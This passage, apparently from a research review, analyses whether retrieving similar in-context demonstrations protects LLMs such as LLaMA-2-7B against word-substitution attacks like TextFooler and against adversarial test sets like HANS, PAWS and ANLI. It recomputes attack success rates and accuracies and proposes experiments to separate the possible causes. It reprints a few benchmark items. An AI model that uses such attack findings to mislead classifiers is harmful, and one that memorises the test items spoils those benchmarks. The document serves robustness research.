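| MR | 92.67 | 92.50 | 92.40 | 92.60 |
| CR | 91.31 | 93.09 | 93.62 | 93.88 |
| RTE | 73.04 | 71.48 | 72.20 | 73.29 |
| MNLI | 53.63 | 57.30 | 57.80 | 54.30 |
| TREC | 76.07 | 79.20 | 87.80 | 86.50 |
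| **Average** | **79.90** | **81.36** | **83.17** | **82.57** |

SBERT has the largest average gain, 3.27 points, but 60% of it comes from TREC, where accuracy rose from 76.07% to 87.8%. Without TREC, SBERT's average gain would be 1.6 points. TREC accounts for an even larger share of Instructor's average gain, which would be only 1.1 points without it. BM25's average gain without TREC would also be 1.1 points, and its largest improvement is on MNLI.

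SBERT loses 0.8 points on RTE and 0.3 on MR, a difference of two or three test inputs in each case. These losses are too small to be meaningful, and so are several of the gains. On SST-2 and CR, every retriever's lead is smaller than the spread between the three random draws. The clearest gain in the table is SBERT's lead on TREC, which is twice the spread.

The TREC task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, and similar examples suit it well. The dataset's conventions determine whether "What is Shakespeare's nickname?" calls for a person or a thing, and a labelled question about someone else's nickname would settle it. TREC also has six labels, and if they were equally common, eight random questions would leave out any given label 23% of the time. Longer prompts should reduce this problem, and SBERT's lead on TREC does shrink from 14 points with two demonstrations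 to 6.5 with sixteen.

On RTE, similar examples often don't indicate the right answer. In the maglev prompt from Yu and colleagues, retrieval found four examples with exactly the same statement as the test input, each paired with a different passage. Their labels are true, false, true and false. The right answer depends on how the statement relates to its own passage, which the other four passages do little to show.

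### Converting attack success rates into accuracy

Rearranging the definition of the attack success rate (ASR) gives the accuracy that remains after an attack:

$$\text{attacked accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

On TREC with random demonstrations, accuracy was 29.6% after TextBugger, 32.3% after TextFooler and 29.9% after BERT-Attack, an average of 30.6%. With demonstrations retrieved by SBERT, it was 49.4%, 47.8% and 46.4%, an average of 47.9%. That is about 17 more correct answers per 100 attacked questions.

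The formula can be used to separate the two sources of this gain. The average ASR on TREC was 59.7% with random selection and 45.5% with SBERT. If SBERT had raised clean accuracy to 87.8% but left the ASR at 59.7%, attacked accuracy would have been 87.8 × 0.403, or about 35%. So just under 5 of the 17 points come from higher clean accuracy, and the other 12 or so come from correct answers surviving the attack more often.

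On MNLI, SBERT did slightly worse than random selection on attack success rate under TextBugger (69.03% against 68.49%). But the model was more accurate with SBERT both before the attack and after it (17.9% against 16.9% after).

The next table gives average clean and attacked accuracy for each number of demonstrations, calculated from Yu and colleagues' appendix. The "retrieved" columns average results across the three retrievers, and attacked accuracy is averaged across the three attacks.

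| Demonstrations | Clean, random | Clean, retrieved | Attacked, random | Attacked, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.2 | 79.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| 4 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 32.8 | 33.2 |
| 8 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 33.4 | 38.3 |
| 16 | 79.9 | 82.6 | 34.1 | 40.5 |

Retrieval had the higher average clean accuracy at every prompt length, as did each retriever separately. But with two demonstrations, retrieval gained 1.5 points on clean text and lost about half a point under attack. (The two implausible zeros for BM25 on CR lower the "retrieved" attacked accuracy by about 0.6 points at both 2 and 4 demonstrations, so there may be no true difference under attack.) A rise in clean accuracy after switching to retrieval therefore doesn't show that robustness has risen too.

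More than half of retrieval's gain in clean accuracy at 16 demonstrations comes from CR, where random selection was unstable and averaged only 84%. If random selection had done as well there as it did with fewer demonstrations, most of that gain would have disappeared.

### Where robustness does cost accuracy

The clearest trade-off is on RTE with BM25. When the number of demonstrations rose from 8 to 16, clean accuracy fell from 71.48% to 64.15%, while accuracy after TextFooler rose from 26.35% to 41.52%. Out of 277 questions, the model got about 20 fewer right on unaltered text and 42 more right after the attack. (The figure of 64.15% must be slightly off, since 177 right answers would be 63.90% and 178 would be 64.26%.)

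Whether this is a good exchange depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $p$ of the inputs has been through TextFooler, the longer prompt gives more right answers overall when

$$15.17\,p > 7.33\,(1-p)$$

which means when $p$ is above about 33%. Few services face attacks on a third of their inputs, so most developers would do better with the shorter prompt. Nor does the exchange work for every attack. Accuracy after BERT-Attack rose from 6.9% to 18.4%, but accuracy after TextBugger fell from 22.4% to 20.9%. The ASR for TextBugger nevertheless improved, from 68.7% to 67.4%, because clean accuracy had fallen even faster. Anyone who looked only at the ASR would see a small gain in robustness where the model had become worse on both kinds of text.

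A longer prompt doesn't have to lower accuracy on RTE. With 16 demonstrations retrieved by SBERT, accuracy on unaltered inputs was 73.98%, slightly higher than with random selection. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 26.7%, about the same as with eight demonstrations retrieved by BM25.

The appendix contains 72 combinations of retriever, dataset and prompt length. Compared with random selection at the same length, retrieval raised both clean accuracy and average attacked accuracy in 34 of them. It lowered clean accuracy but raised attacked accuracy in 15. In 13 it did the reverse, in nine it lowered both, and in the last one attacked accuracy was equal. Ten of the 15 trade-offs cost less than two points of clean accuracy. These are the other five:

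| Dataset | Retriever | Demonstrations | Clean, random → retrieved | Attacked, random → retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | BM25 | 16 | 73.5 → 64.2 | 7.3 → 27.0 |
| SST-2 | SBERT | 4 | 94.5 → 87.8 | 45.3 → 47.5 |
| RTE | Instructor | 16 | 73.5 → 69.3 | 7.3 → 13.5 |
| RTE | BM25 | 4 | 70.9 → 68.6 | 13.5 → 15.4 |
| SST-2 | SBERT | 2 | 94.7 → 92.4 | 44.3 → 50.5 |

Three of the five are on RTE. On SST-2 with four demonstrations, accuracy falls by almost 7 points on clean text and rises by only 2 under attack. This result looks unusual, because SBERT's clean accuracy on SST-2 was 92.4% with two demonstrations and 95.2% with eight.

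The opposite pattern was most extreme for BM25 on TREC with four demonstrations, where clean accuracy rose from 70.5% to 82.8% but average attacked accuracy fell from 24.5% to 12.9%. Part of that fall may be an error in the data. BM25's accuracy after TextBugger is 26% with two demonstrations, 5% with four and 39.6% with eight, and such a drop and recovery is strange for prompts that differ only in length.

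With 8 or 16 demonstrations, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose in 27 of 36 combinations, and only the two trade-offs on RTE lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. So for LLaMA-2-7B with prompts of that length, retrieval usually improved robustness without reducing clean accuracy. With two or four demonstrations, both accuracies rose in only seven of 36 combinations.

### Does retrieval still raise accuracy on newer models?

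The studies below compared retrieved and random demonstrations on newer models. They measured accuracy only on unaltered inputs, so they can confirm or weaken the finding on clean accuracy but not the one on robustness.

The largest gain in accuracy comes from Gao, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *SVA-ICL*. They asked DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model, to rate the severity of security flaws in C and C++ programs as low, medium, high or critical. The model rated 61.75% of 1,208 flaws correctly with four random demonstrations and 77.07% with the four most similar ones. They measured similarity mainly from the code and partly from the written description of each flaw.

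This task is well suited to retrieval. With no demonstrations, the model scored 44.2%, less than the 47.8% it would have scored by always answering "high", so it evidently needed examples to learn how the severity scale works. The pool and the test flaws were also random samples of the same 12,071 records, which came from at most about a thousand projects. A test flaw's nearest neighbours could therefore easily come from the same program, or even from the same faulty piece of code. A company that assesses flaws in a program it has never seen might gain less from retrieval.

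Gao and colleagues also grouped the test flaws by how similar the demonstrations were to each flaw. Accuracy was 73.4% where the average similarity was below 0.2, and 81.1% where it was at least 0.5. This fits the idea that closer examples help more, although flaws with close neighbours may be more common types that are easier to rate. Even with the least similar demonstrations, accuracy was far above the 61.75% for random selection.

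The similarity measure may matter a great deal. Selecting demonstrations by the written descriptions alone gave 46.8% accuracy, well below random selection. Giving the code 10% of the weight raised accuracy to 76.0%. That jump is surprising for a small change in weights, so something else in the set-up may also have differed.

An earlier study compares several kinds of task with one model. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-3.5 16 demonstrations, either drawn at random or retrieved with SBERT:

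| Tasks | Random | SBERT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 70.7 | 76.7 | +6.0 |
| Sentiment of poems | 70.2 | 76.0 | +5.8 |
| Hate speech (HateSpeech18) | 74.2 | 78.2 | +4.0 |
| Hate, emotion and irony in tweets | 64.5 | 68.1 | +3.6 |
| Four language tasks from GLUE | 76.6 | 73.4 | −3.2 |
| **Average** | **71.2** | **74.5** | **+3.3** |

The average gain is almost the same as SBERT's in the main test, and the exception is similar. The four GLUE tasks involve judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two sentences mean the same, or (in two tasks, including RTE) whether one sentence follows from another. Texts about the same subject can easily have different correct answers in these tasks. MNLI doesn't fit this explanation, since BM25 and SBERT both gained about four points on it in the main test, so the type of task is only a rough guide.

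### A better baseline than random selection

The most recent comparison of this kind on text found little benefit from retrieval. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher, 2026) tested whether four open models, including Gemma-4 26B and Qwen3.5 9B, could identify German tweets that amounted to criminal defamation. Adding eight demonstrations raised the average score from 0.495 to 0.574, on a scale that gives equal weight to the criminal and the lawful tweets. But choosing the demonstrations with BM25, embeddings or a mixture of the two was only marginally better than choosing them at random.

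There are two plausible reasons. First, whether a tweet is criminal depends on fine distinctions, such as whether an insult targets a particular person, so criminal and lawful tweets may use the same words. Second, Gnadt and colleagues gave every prompt in their main tests equal numbers of criminal and lawful examples. If a tweet's neighbours are mostly lawful, their labels are a useful hint, and an even split removes it.

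They then searched at random for one set of eight examples that worked well for Gemma-4 26B. Using that set for every tweet beat retrieval. Xu and Zhang had found a similar result with GPT-3.5. They drew ten random sets, kept the one that did best on 100 validation examples, and reached an average accuracy of 75.8%, compared with 74.5% for SBERT.

Random selection is therefore a weak baseline, because it includes bad draws that a developer with some spare labelled data could easily discard. Yu and colleagues averaged three random draws and did not test a carefully chosen fixed set, which may achieve part of retrieval's gain on clean text.

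A language model given retrieved examples is not always more accurate than a simple rule that uses only those examples' labels. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) tested Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-8B on 19 tabular datasets, where each example is a row of values. Accuracy with retrieved demonstrations rose as the pool grew, but a vote among the same neighbours had a higher average accuracy than either model at every pool size. In the earlier GPT-3 experiment on film reviews, the same kind of vote was no better than chance, while the model scored 92%. On the German tweets, copying the label of the most similar tweet scored 0.644, which only Gemma-4 26B consistently beat.

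### Worked reasoning examples and very long prompts

Similar examples have not reliably improved accuracy when the demonstrations contain worked reasoning. In *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with one, two, four or six solved problems in the prompt. Random problems gave higher accuracy than similar ones in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and their average advantage across all 12 was 1.3 percentage points. The gap was largest for Llama 3 8B with two demonstrations, at 73.6% accuracy with random problems and 69.0% with similar ones.

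One possible reason is that the model copies details from the examples. Yan and colleagues describe a case in which a solved problem mentioned jars that each hold 160 quarters, and the model used that number in its answer to a different problem. They developed a way to block the influence of isolated words and numbers in the examples. Based on their reported results, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points when the examples were similar problems and 1.4 points when they were random ones. This is consistent with similar problems being more distracting, but the difference is small.

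Stronger models may not need worked examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that recent models were usually no more accurate with eight retrieved examples than with none, and sometimes less accurate. The examples mainly showed the models how to format their answers.

Similar examples are also only slightly more effective than random ones when a prompt contains a large number of examples, according to *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025). The paper therefore proposes combining a few similar examples for each input with a much larger random set that stays the same, so that the model only has to process that set once.

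## Does retrieval help on test sets written to mislead models?

Retrieval based on similarity alone seems to make models slightly worse on these test sets. He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, compared random and retrieved demonstrations on seven sets of deliberately tricky sentence pairs. Choosing examples with BM25 or by embedding similarity lowered average accuracy by 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points. A method that also selects for variety raised accuracy with one model and lowered it with another. These results are compatible with the lower attack success rate that Yu and colleagues found for edited inputs, because similar examples are a better guide to the right answer there.

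### How adversarial test sets work

TextFooler and similar attacks tailor their changes to the model under test. Researchers assemble an adversarial test set in advance and give every model the same items. The items defeat shortcuts, rules of thumb that give the right answer on most ordinary examples. Most items have no unaltered version to compare with, so researchers report accuracy instead of ASR.

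This item comes from HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated from templates:

```
Premise: The doctor was paid by the actor.
Hypothesis: The doctor paid the actor.
```

The model has to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis. Here the premise doesn't, because the actor did the paying. But every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so a model that answers "yes" whenever the words match will get this wrong.

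Models can learn that shortcut from MNLI because it usually gives the right answer there. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in the training data that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. BERT, trained on that data, failed every HANS item that simply swapped the subject and object.

PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. It includes misleading pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The best models of the time scored below 40% on it, but reached 85% after training on similar examples.

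People wrote the ANLI examples instead of generating them from templates. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) showed paid workers a passage and a label, and asked them to write a statement that fitted the label but fooled a model. Other workers checked the statements that succeeded. The team then trained a stronger model on the results and repeated the process twice, so items from the second round fooled models that had already learned from the first.

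### Random and retrieved examples compared

Besides HANS and ANLI, He and colleagues used five sets of sentence pairs. ISCS contains pairs in which individual words point to the wrong label, and PISP contains pairs that break other surface patterns. NaN tests negation that affects only part of a sentence. ST adds distractions such as misspellings and meaningless padding. PICD consists of items from SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, that a simple classifier got wrong when given only the second sentence.

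Every prompt held eight demonstrations. They came from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human-written explanations, for six of the seven test sets, and from ANLI's own training set for ANLI. The team compared the average result from four random draws with the results from three retrieval methods: BM25, cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, and SET-BSR.

SET-BSR comes from *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning*. It compares words by their meaning in context and chooses a set of examples that together cover as much of the test input as possible. If one example already covers the first half of a sentence, the method favours another that covers the rest.

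The models were Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Both date from 2023. These are their accuracies in percent:

| Model | Selection | SNLI | Adversarial average | Adversarial change from random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Random | 67.1 | 57.2 | |
| Zephyr | BM25 | 70.1 | 53.7 | −3.5 |
| Zephyr | Cosine | 77.0 | 55.6 | −1.6 |
| Zephyr | SET-BSR | 79.9 | 59.7 | +2.5 |
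| GPT-3.5-turbo | Random | 71.9 | 61.4 | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | BM25 | 71.4 | 56.0 | −5.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Cosine | 75.0 | 58.1 | −3.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | SET-BSR | 77.4 | 59.5 | −1.9 |

Retrieval raised accuracy on ordinary SNLI items in five of the six comparisons and lowered it on adversarial ones in five. (The paper's text puts the largest SNLI gain at 17.8%, but its own table gives 12.8 points.)

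Some of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The spreads that He and colleagues report for each test set suggest that the adversarial average for random selection varies by at most about 1.5 points between draws. Cosine's loss with Zephyr is barely larger than that, and SET-BSR's gain and loss are both less than twice as large. BM25's losses and cosine's loss with GPT-3.5-turbo are more convincing.

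ANLI also makes up a third of the adversarial average. The published figures for random selection match the reported average only if each of ANLI's three rounds counts as a separate test set. He and colleagues report only the average for the retrieval methods, so it is unclear whether retrieval did badly on all seven sets or mainly on ANLI.

### Is this overfitting?

He and colleagues suggest that retrieval methods may overfit to ordinary test sets. Overfitting normally means that training has fitted a model too closely to its examples. BM25 retrieval involves no training, so here the term can only mean that retrieval helps when test inputs resemble the example pool and fails when they don't.

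Their main evidence is the gap between SNLI and adversarial accuracy, which is about 10 points with random selection and 15 to 21 points with retrieval. But the gap can also widen when a method improves accuracy on ordinary text. With Zephyr, cosine retrieval widened the gap by 11.5 points, 9.9 of which came from higher accuracy on SNLI.

With each model, SET-BSR was the best retriever on both SNLI and adversarial items, and BM25 was the worst on both. This suggests that retrieval doesn't trade adversarial accuracy for ordinary accuracy, since the retriever with the largest gain on SNLI should then lose the most on adversarial items. With GPT-3.5-turbo, BM25 lost 5.4 points on adversarial items without gaining anything on SNLI, so it looks as if it chose less useful examples.

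Honda and Oka (2025) later found a different pattern with newer models in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*. They tested SET-BSR with GPT-4o and Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open model, both from 2024. The entries below show how many points SET-BSR gained or lost compared with random selection. QQP is an ordinary set of question pairs from Quora, and the version of PAWS here is built from QQP.

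| Test set | Pool | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary) | SNLI | −0.4 | +2.2 |
| HANS | SNLI | −2.7 | +2.4 |
| NaN | SNLI | +1.7 | +2.7 |
| PISP | SNLI | +2.1 | −0.1 |
| ST | SNLI | −0.3 | +2.0 |
| ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 1 | +3.8 | +6.3 |
| ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 1 | −2.4 | −3.9 |
| ANLI round 3 | ANLI round 1 | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| QQP (ordinary) | QQP | +1.6 | −3.1 |
| PAWS | QQP | +7.1 | +5.6 |

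SET-BSR gained an average of 1.1 points with GPT-4o and 1.5 with Phi-4 across the eight adversarial sets. Without PAWS, the average gains would be 0.3 and 0.9 points. With GPT-4o, retrieval did not improve results on SNLI, where random selection already scored 91%. The large SNLI gains and adversarial losses of 2023 may therefore be due as much to the models tested then as to retrieval. But Honda and Oka tested only SET-BSR, the strongest of the three retrievers, so their results don't show whether BM25 or cosine similarity still lowers adversarial accuracy.

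### Adding explanations to the demonstrations

He and colleagues favour a different method, which keeps random selection but adds a written explanation to each demonstration. It has three steps.

1. People write an explanation for one example of each label.
2. GPT-3.5-turbo sees those and writes similar explanations for the eight demonstrations.
3. The model being tested sees the explained demonstrations, then writes its own explanation for the test input before giving a label.

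This raised the adversarial average from 57.2% to 63.7% with Zephyr and from 61.4% to 69.8% with GPT-3.5-turbo, well above the average with any retriever. SNLI accuracy also rose, to 74.2% and 75.5% respectively. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When GPT-3.5-turbo wrote them without human examples to imitate, they were long and sometimes inconsistent, and four of the five models in the study did worse than with no explanations.

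As a control, the team shuffled the explanations so that each one accompanied the wrong demonstration. GPT-3.5-turbo then did worse than with plain demonstrations. Unrelated explanations written by people had the same effect. So the benefit doesn't come from simply having more text in the prompt. The control can't show how much a model learns from good explanations, though, because a mismatched explanation is an example of bad reasoning, which the model may copy.

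Honda and Oka ran a more informative control with GPT-4o. They left the demonstrations unexplained and told the model to think step by step. This worked about as well as explained demonstrations:

| ANLI round | Plain demonstrations | Explained demonstrations | Plain, with step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| 2 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 61.6 | 65.1 | 66.0 |

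For GPT-4o, most of the benefit seems to come from reasoning before answering. The comparison with retrieval is therefore less fair than it looks, because models given retrieved demonstrations answered immediately. He et al. did not combine the two methods because they considered it too expensive to write explanations for an entire pool of examples. An instruction to reason step by step doesn't require those explanations, so a developer could use it with retrieval.

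### Two reasons retrieval could fail

One possible reason is that the pool comes from a different kind of text than the test set, so even its closest examples may be poor guides. He and colleagues changed the pool while still selecting examples at random. With GPT-3.5-turbo, replacing e-SNLI demonstrations with ANLI ones raised accuracy from 52.6% to 62.4% on ANLI's first round and from 43.9% to 51.7% on its second. ANLI's passages are much longer than SNLI's photo captions, which may explain part of the difference. On NaN and PICD, the choice of pool changed accuracy by less than a point.

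Adding demonstrations may lower accuracy when they don't match the test inputs. *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification* reports that accuracy fell as the number of demonstrations rose when the demonstrations came from a different domain or dialect, or when the test set was adversarial. Yu and colleagues drew their pool and test inputs from the same datasets, and found that retrieval's advantage grew as prompts got longer.

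The other possible reason is misleading similarity, where an example looks like the test input but has a different answer. As *Dr.ICL* points out, standard retrievers mostly find examples about the same subject, which don't necessarily show how to solve the task. For the HANS item above, BM25 would look for pairs that mention doctors, actors and payment, but it would ignore the word order that decides the answer. If it did find pairs with complete word overlap, most would probably support the shortcut, about seven out of eight at the rate in MNLI's training data.

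The ANLI results from Honda and Oka fit this explanation. Their example pool came from the first round. SET-BSR raised accuracy on that round but lowered it on the second, even though the passages in both rounds came from Wikipedia. One important difference is that the second-round items had fooled models trained on first-round examples, so patterns learned from those examples may well be wrong for the second round. The second-round drop with GPT-4o is only about as large as the spread between random draws, but the drop with Phi-4 is much larger than its spread.

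Results on PAWS suggest the opposite. The sentences in each PAWS pair share nearly all their words whether or not they mean the same thing, so misleading similarity should be a serious problem, yet SET-BSR's largest gain with GPT-4o was on this dataset. Perhaps it matters more that the example pool comes from the same source as the test set. SET-BSR's search for varied examples may also have helped.

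The best evidence on both explanations comes from Xu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust In-Context Learning*. They gave six open models demonstrations from one domain and tested them on others. For sentiment, they drew demonstrations from the same pool for three test sets. On SST, a set of film reviews not designed to mislead models, embedding retrieval did better than random selection with three models and worse with three. On DynaSent, whose creators looked for sentences that sentiment models get wrong, it did worse than random selection with all six, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. It also did worse with five of the six on an adversarial test set for a separate task, recognising toxic comments.

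A mismatched pool therefore seems enough to remove retrieval's usual advantage, and adversarial items can turn it into a disadvantage. The evidence is weak, because most of the differences are small and DynaSent may also be less like the pool than SST is. The ANLI results in this study don't help settle the question, because the models scored between 32% and 38% with either method, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

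Xu and colleagues also suggest that larger models are more easily misled by similar examples from the wrong domain. Their evidence is a task in which models pick out names in a text. Retrieval made no difference to GPT-4o-mini's score on this task and lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's by one point, so the suggestion has little support.

### Why edited inputs are different

Retrieval relies on similar texts having similar answers, so it helps against word-swap attacks but can hurt on HANS and PAWS. When an attack turns "a dull plot" into "a muted plot", the review is still negative, so other complaints about dull plots are still good examples to show the model. In HANS and PAWS, the words stay the same but the answer changes, so similar texts can be misleading examples.

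The same applies to small changes in spelling. A model should ignore TextBugger's typos, but in one of the test items that He and colleagues print, the correct answer depends on a single letter. The passage gives a film director's name as Lee Doo-yong, while the statement to be judged gives it as Lee Doo-dong. The model treated the difference as a spelling error and accepted the statement, although the correct label was "contradiction".

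The two studies also use different measures, ASR and accuracy. Retrieval can lower the ASR by protecting answers the model already had right, without helping it solve harder problems it would have got wrong anyway. Retrieval could therefore improve the ASR on film reviews and still reduce accuracy on HANS.

The choice of tasks makes the results look more different than they are. All seven adversarial sets in the comparison require the model to judge how two texts relate. Yu and colleagues included two tasks of that kind, MNLI and RTE, and retrieval was unreliable on both. It helped more reliably with judging sentiment and sorting questions by type, where texts with similar wording more often have the same label.

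### Separating mismatch from misleading similarity

HANS would suit an experiment on this because its templates can also generate examples for the pool. For each test item, researchers could build four prompts, two with examples from the HANS templates and two with examples from SNLI. Within each pair, the examples closest to the test item would have the right label in one prompt and the wrong label in the other. Every prompt would need equal numbers of each label, in an order that favours neither, to avoid the label biases that Zhao and colleagues found.

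The two explanations predict different results. In this table, a "loss" means lower accuracy than with random examples drawn from the same pool and with the same balance of labels.

| Pool | Label of the closest examples | If mismatch is to blame | If misleading similarity is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS templates | Right | No loss | No loss |
| HANS templates | Wrong | No loss | Loss |
| SNLI | Right | Loss | No loss |
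| SNLI | Wrong | Loss | Loss |

Both causes could operate at once, in which case the loss should be largest in the last row.

A simpler check uses only PICD. Its items come from the SNLI test set, so they match the e-SNLI pool in subject and style and differ from ordinary SNLI items mainly in being harder. If retrieval lowers accuracy on PICD but raises it on the rest of SNLI, a mismatch in the kind of text can't be the cause of the drop.

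## Why might retrieval help, and does it still work when the input is altered before retrieval?

Researchers have not established why retrieval lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in the main test. Similar examples might give the model context that offsets a misleading word, supply a label for it to copy, or make it more confident before the attack begins. It is also unclear how much of the benefit would remain in a deployed system, which has to retrieve examples using only the altered text. Yu and colleagues don't say whether their test worked the same way. Studies from 2026 show that changing one word of a short query can make retrieval noticeably worse.

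### Context that offsets a misleading word

Yu and colleagues suggest that synonyms and typos exploit what the model learned about words during training. Related examples add knowledge about the case at hand, so a single odd word has less influence. For example, a model classifying the review "a muted plot and wooden acting" may have learned that "muted" is a mild or even flattering word, but a demonstration that pans another film for its wooden acting would still point to "negative".

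This is an interpretation of the results that the study did not test. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they show how the attacks can be applied "but not why".

If the explanation is right, retrieval should help more when the prompt contains more related examples. The improvement from four to eight demonstrations fits that. The results on MR fit less well, because retrieval made no difference there, even though the retrieved film reviews should supply plenty of context.

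### Copying the label of a similar example

A model might instead find the demonstration that looks most like the test input and repeat its label. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) called this the copying effect. They put the test review among the demonstrations, with either the right or the wrong label, and counted how often the model repeated that label. On CR, the set of customer comments, GPT-J repeated the label 90.8% of the time when it was right and 73.9% when it was wrong. For GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the figures were 94.2% and 81.7%.

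The results with wrong labels are more informative. GPT-J scored 84.4% on CR with ordinary random demonstrations, so it would have given the wrong label only about 16% of the time if it had not been copying.

Less extreme similarity also had an effect. Lyu and colleagues built demonstrations by giving random labels to sentences from a large text collection. GPT-J scored 77.8% on CR with randomly chosen sentences and 62.1% with the sentences closest to the test review. Min and colleagues had found that random labels do little harm when demonstrations are drawn at random, so a label seems to matter more when its text resembles the input.

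These figures may exaggerate copying in ordinary prompts, because they come from a reversed scoring method that measures how probable the review is after each label. If the prompt already contains the same review after "terrible", the model will assign it a high probability after that label. With ordinary scoring, which Yu and colleagues used, the 16-point gap on CR shrank to 6 points, well within the spread between random draws.

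Copying the closest demonstration's label would protect a model against altered inputs as long as that label is right. This could explain SBERT's large gain on TREC, where similar questions usually have the same kind of answer. But retrieval with two demonstrations made attacks on TREC slightly more successful. If copying were the explanation, retrieval should have helped there too, because one near-duplicate is enough to copy from.

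Newer models may also copy less. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on prompts with made-up words, such as this one:

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug = ?
```

The first four lines define the endings, so the right answer is "wug-or-nak". A model that copies the closest example, "big one zud", answers "wug-or-um". Of the total probability assigned to these two answers, six models gave at least 70% to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since the older Pythia-12B copied while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B followed the rule.

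Yang and colleagues then hid one part of the prompt at a time from each model. For the Pythia models that copied, hiding the ending of the closest example changed the balance between the two answers about twice as much as hiding the word "many" in the question. For models that followed the rule, hiding "many" had several times the effect of hiding the ending.

If retrieval protects models mainly through copying, it may therefore protect newer models less. This is uncertain because classifying a film review involves no explicit rule, and a model that joins endings correctly might still rely on a near-duplicate's label.

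Training can also affect label copying. According to *Contrast Matters* (2026), models trained with similar examples in their prompts copied labels more blindly than models trained with contrasting ones.

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) traces copying errors to particular neurons, for example when a model asked to count the vowels in "Florida" gives the answer from a demonstration. Researchers could test whether copying explains retrieval's advantage by disabling those neurons and repeating the attacks. If the advantage disappeared while clean accuracy held up, copying would be the likely cause.

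### Starting from higher confidence

Retrieval might also help without counteracting the altered words. If similar demonstrations make the model more confident in its label for the original text, an attack has to reduce that confidence by more to change the label.

In the invented example from the first section, changing "dull" to "muted" and "wooden" to "stiff" took the model's confidence in "negative" from 95% to 46%. In terms of odds, that is a fall from 19 to 1 to about 0.85 to 1, so the two changes together divided the odds by about 22. Suppose they would do the same whatever the demonstrations. If $p$ is the starting confidence, the right answer survives when

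$$\frac{p}{1-p} > 22.3$$

which means when $p$ is above 95.7%. A starting confidence of 98% would fall to 69%, and the model would still answer "negative". A small gain in confidence can therefore save an answer, although the attack could go on to change a third word. If this is how retrieval works, successful attacks should need more changes, and a more thorough search should remove much of the benefit.

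Yu and colleagues don't report confidence. Clean accuracy is a rough substitute, and it doesn't follow the ASR closely. On RTE, for example, BM25 cut the ASR even though clean accuracy fell slightly. Higher confidence could still explain the lower ASR, because a model can become more confident in its correct answers without answering more questions correctly.

### How to tell the explanations apart

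Two comparisons would help. Researchers could make both with existing kinds of attack, and would only have to record the model's starting confidence and the labels of the retrieved demonstrations.

| Attacked inputs to compare | If context helps | If the model copies labels | If confidence is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose closest demonstration has the wrong label | Retrieval may still help | Retrieval hurts | Retrieval helps only where it raised starting confidence |
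| Those with equal starting confidence under random selection and retrieval | Retrieval helps | Retrieval helps if the closest label is right | No difference |

All three effects could operate at once, and their shares could differ between tasks.

Theory offers little guidance so far. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes the theory of adversarial robustness in in-context learning as relatively underexplored, and examines whether a simplified transformer, the type of network behind language models, can use unaltered demonstrations to classify altered inputs correctly. That model's robustness comes from adversarial training before it is given any task, while retrieval is meant to work on a model without such training. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness in In-Context Learning*, Zhang derives worst-case guarantees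 for a similarly simplified transformer when the test tasks differ from the training tasks. Neither result explains why similar demonstrations should protect LLaMA-2-7B better than random ones.

### Did the test retrieve examples again after each change?

An attack tries many altered versions of each input. Yu and colleagues could have retrieved demonstrations once, for the original text, and kept them throughout the attack. They could also have retrieved a new set for every altered version. If $R(x)$ stands for the demonstrations retrieved for the original text $x$, and $x'$ is an altered version, the model computes one of these probabilities for each label $y$:

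$$p(y \mid R(x), x') \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(y \mid R(x'), x')$$

The paper doesn't say whether demonstrations are retrieved only once or again after the input is altered. It gives one example of each test-input attack, and in all three the demonstrations are the same before and after. That suggests a single retrieval but doesn't prove it, because all three examples come from RTE, and the attack changed only a short statement and left the long passage alone. A retriever that uses both could easily return the same demonstrations twice. In the TextFooler example, the altered statement no longer contains "supreme", "judges" or "sentence", but the passage still contains all three.

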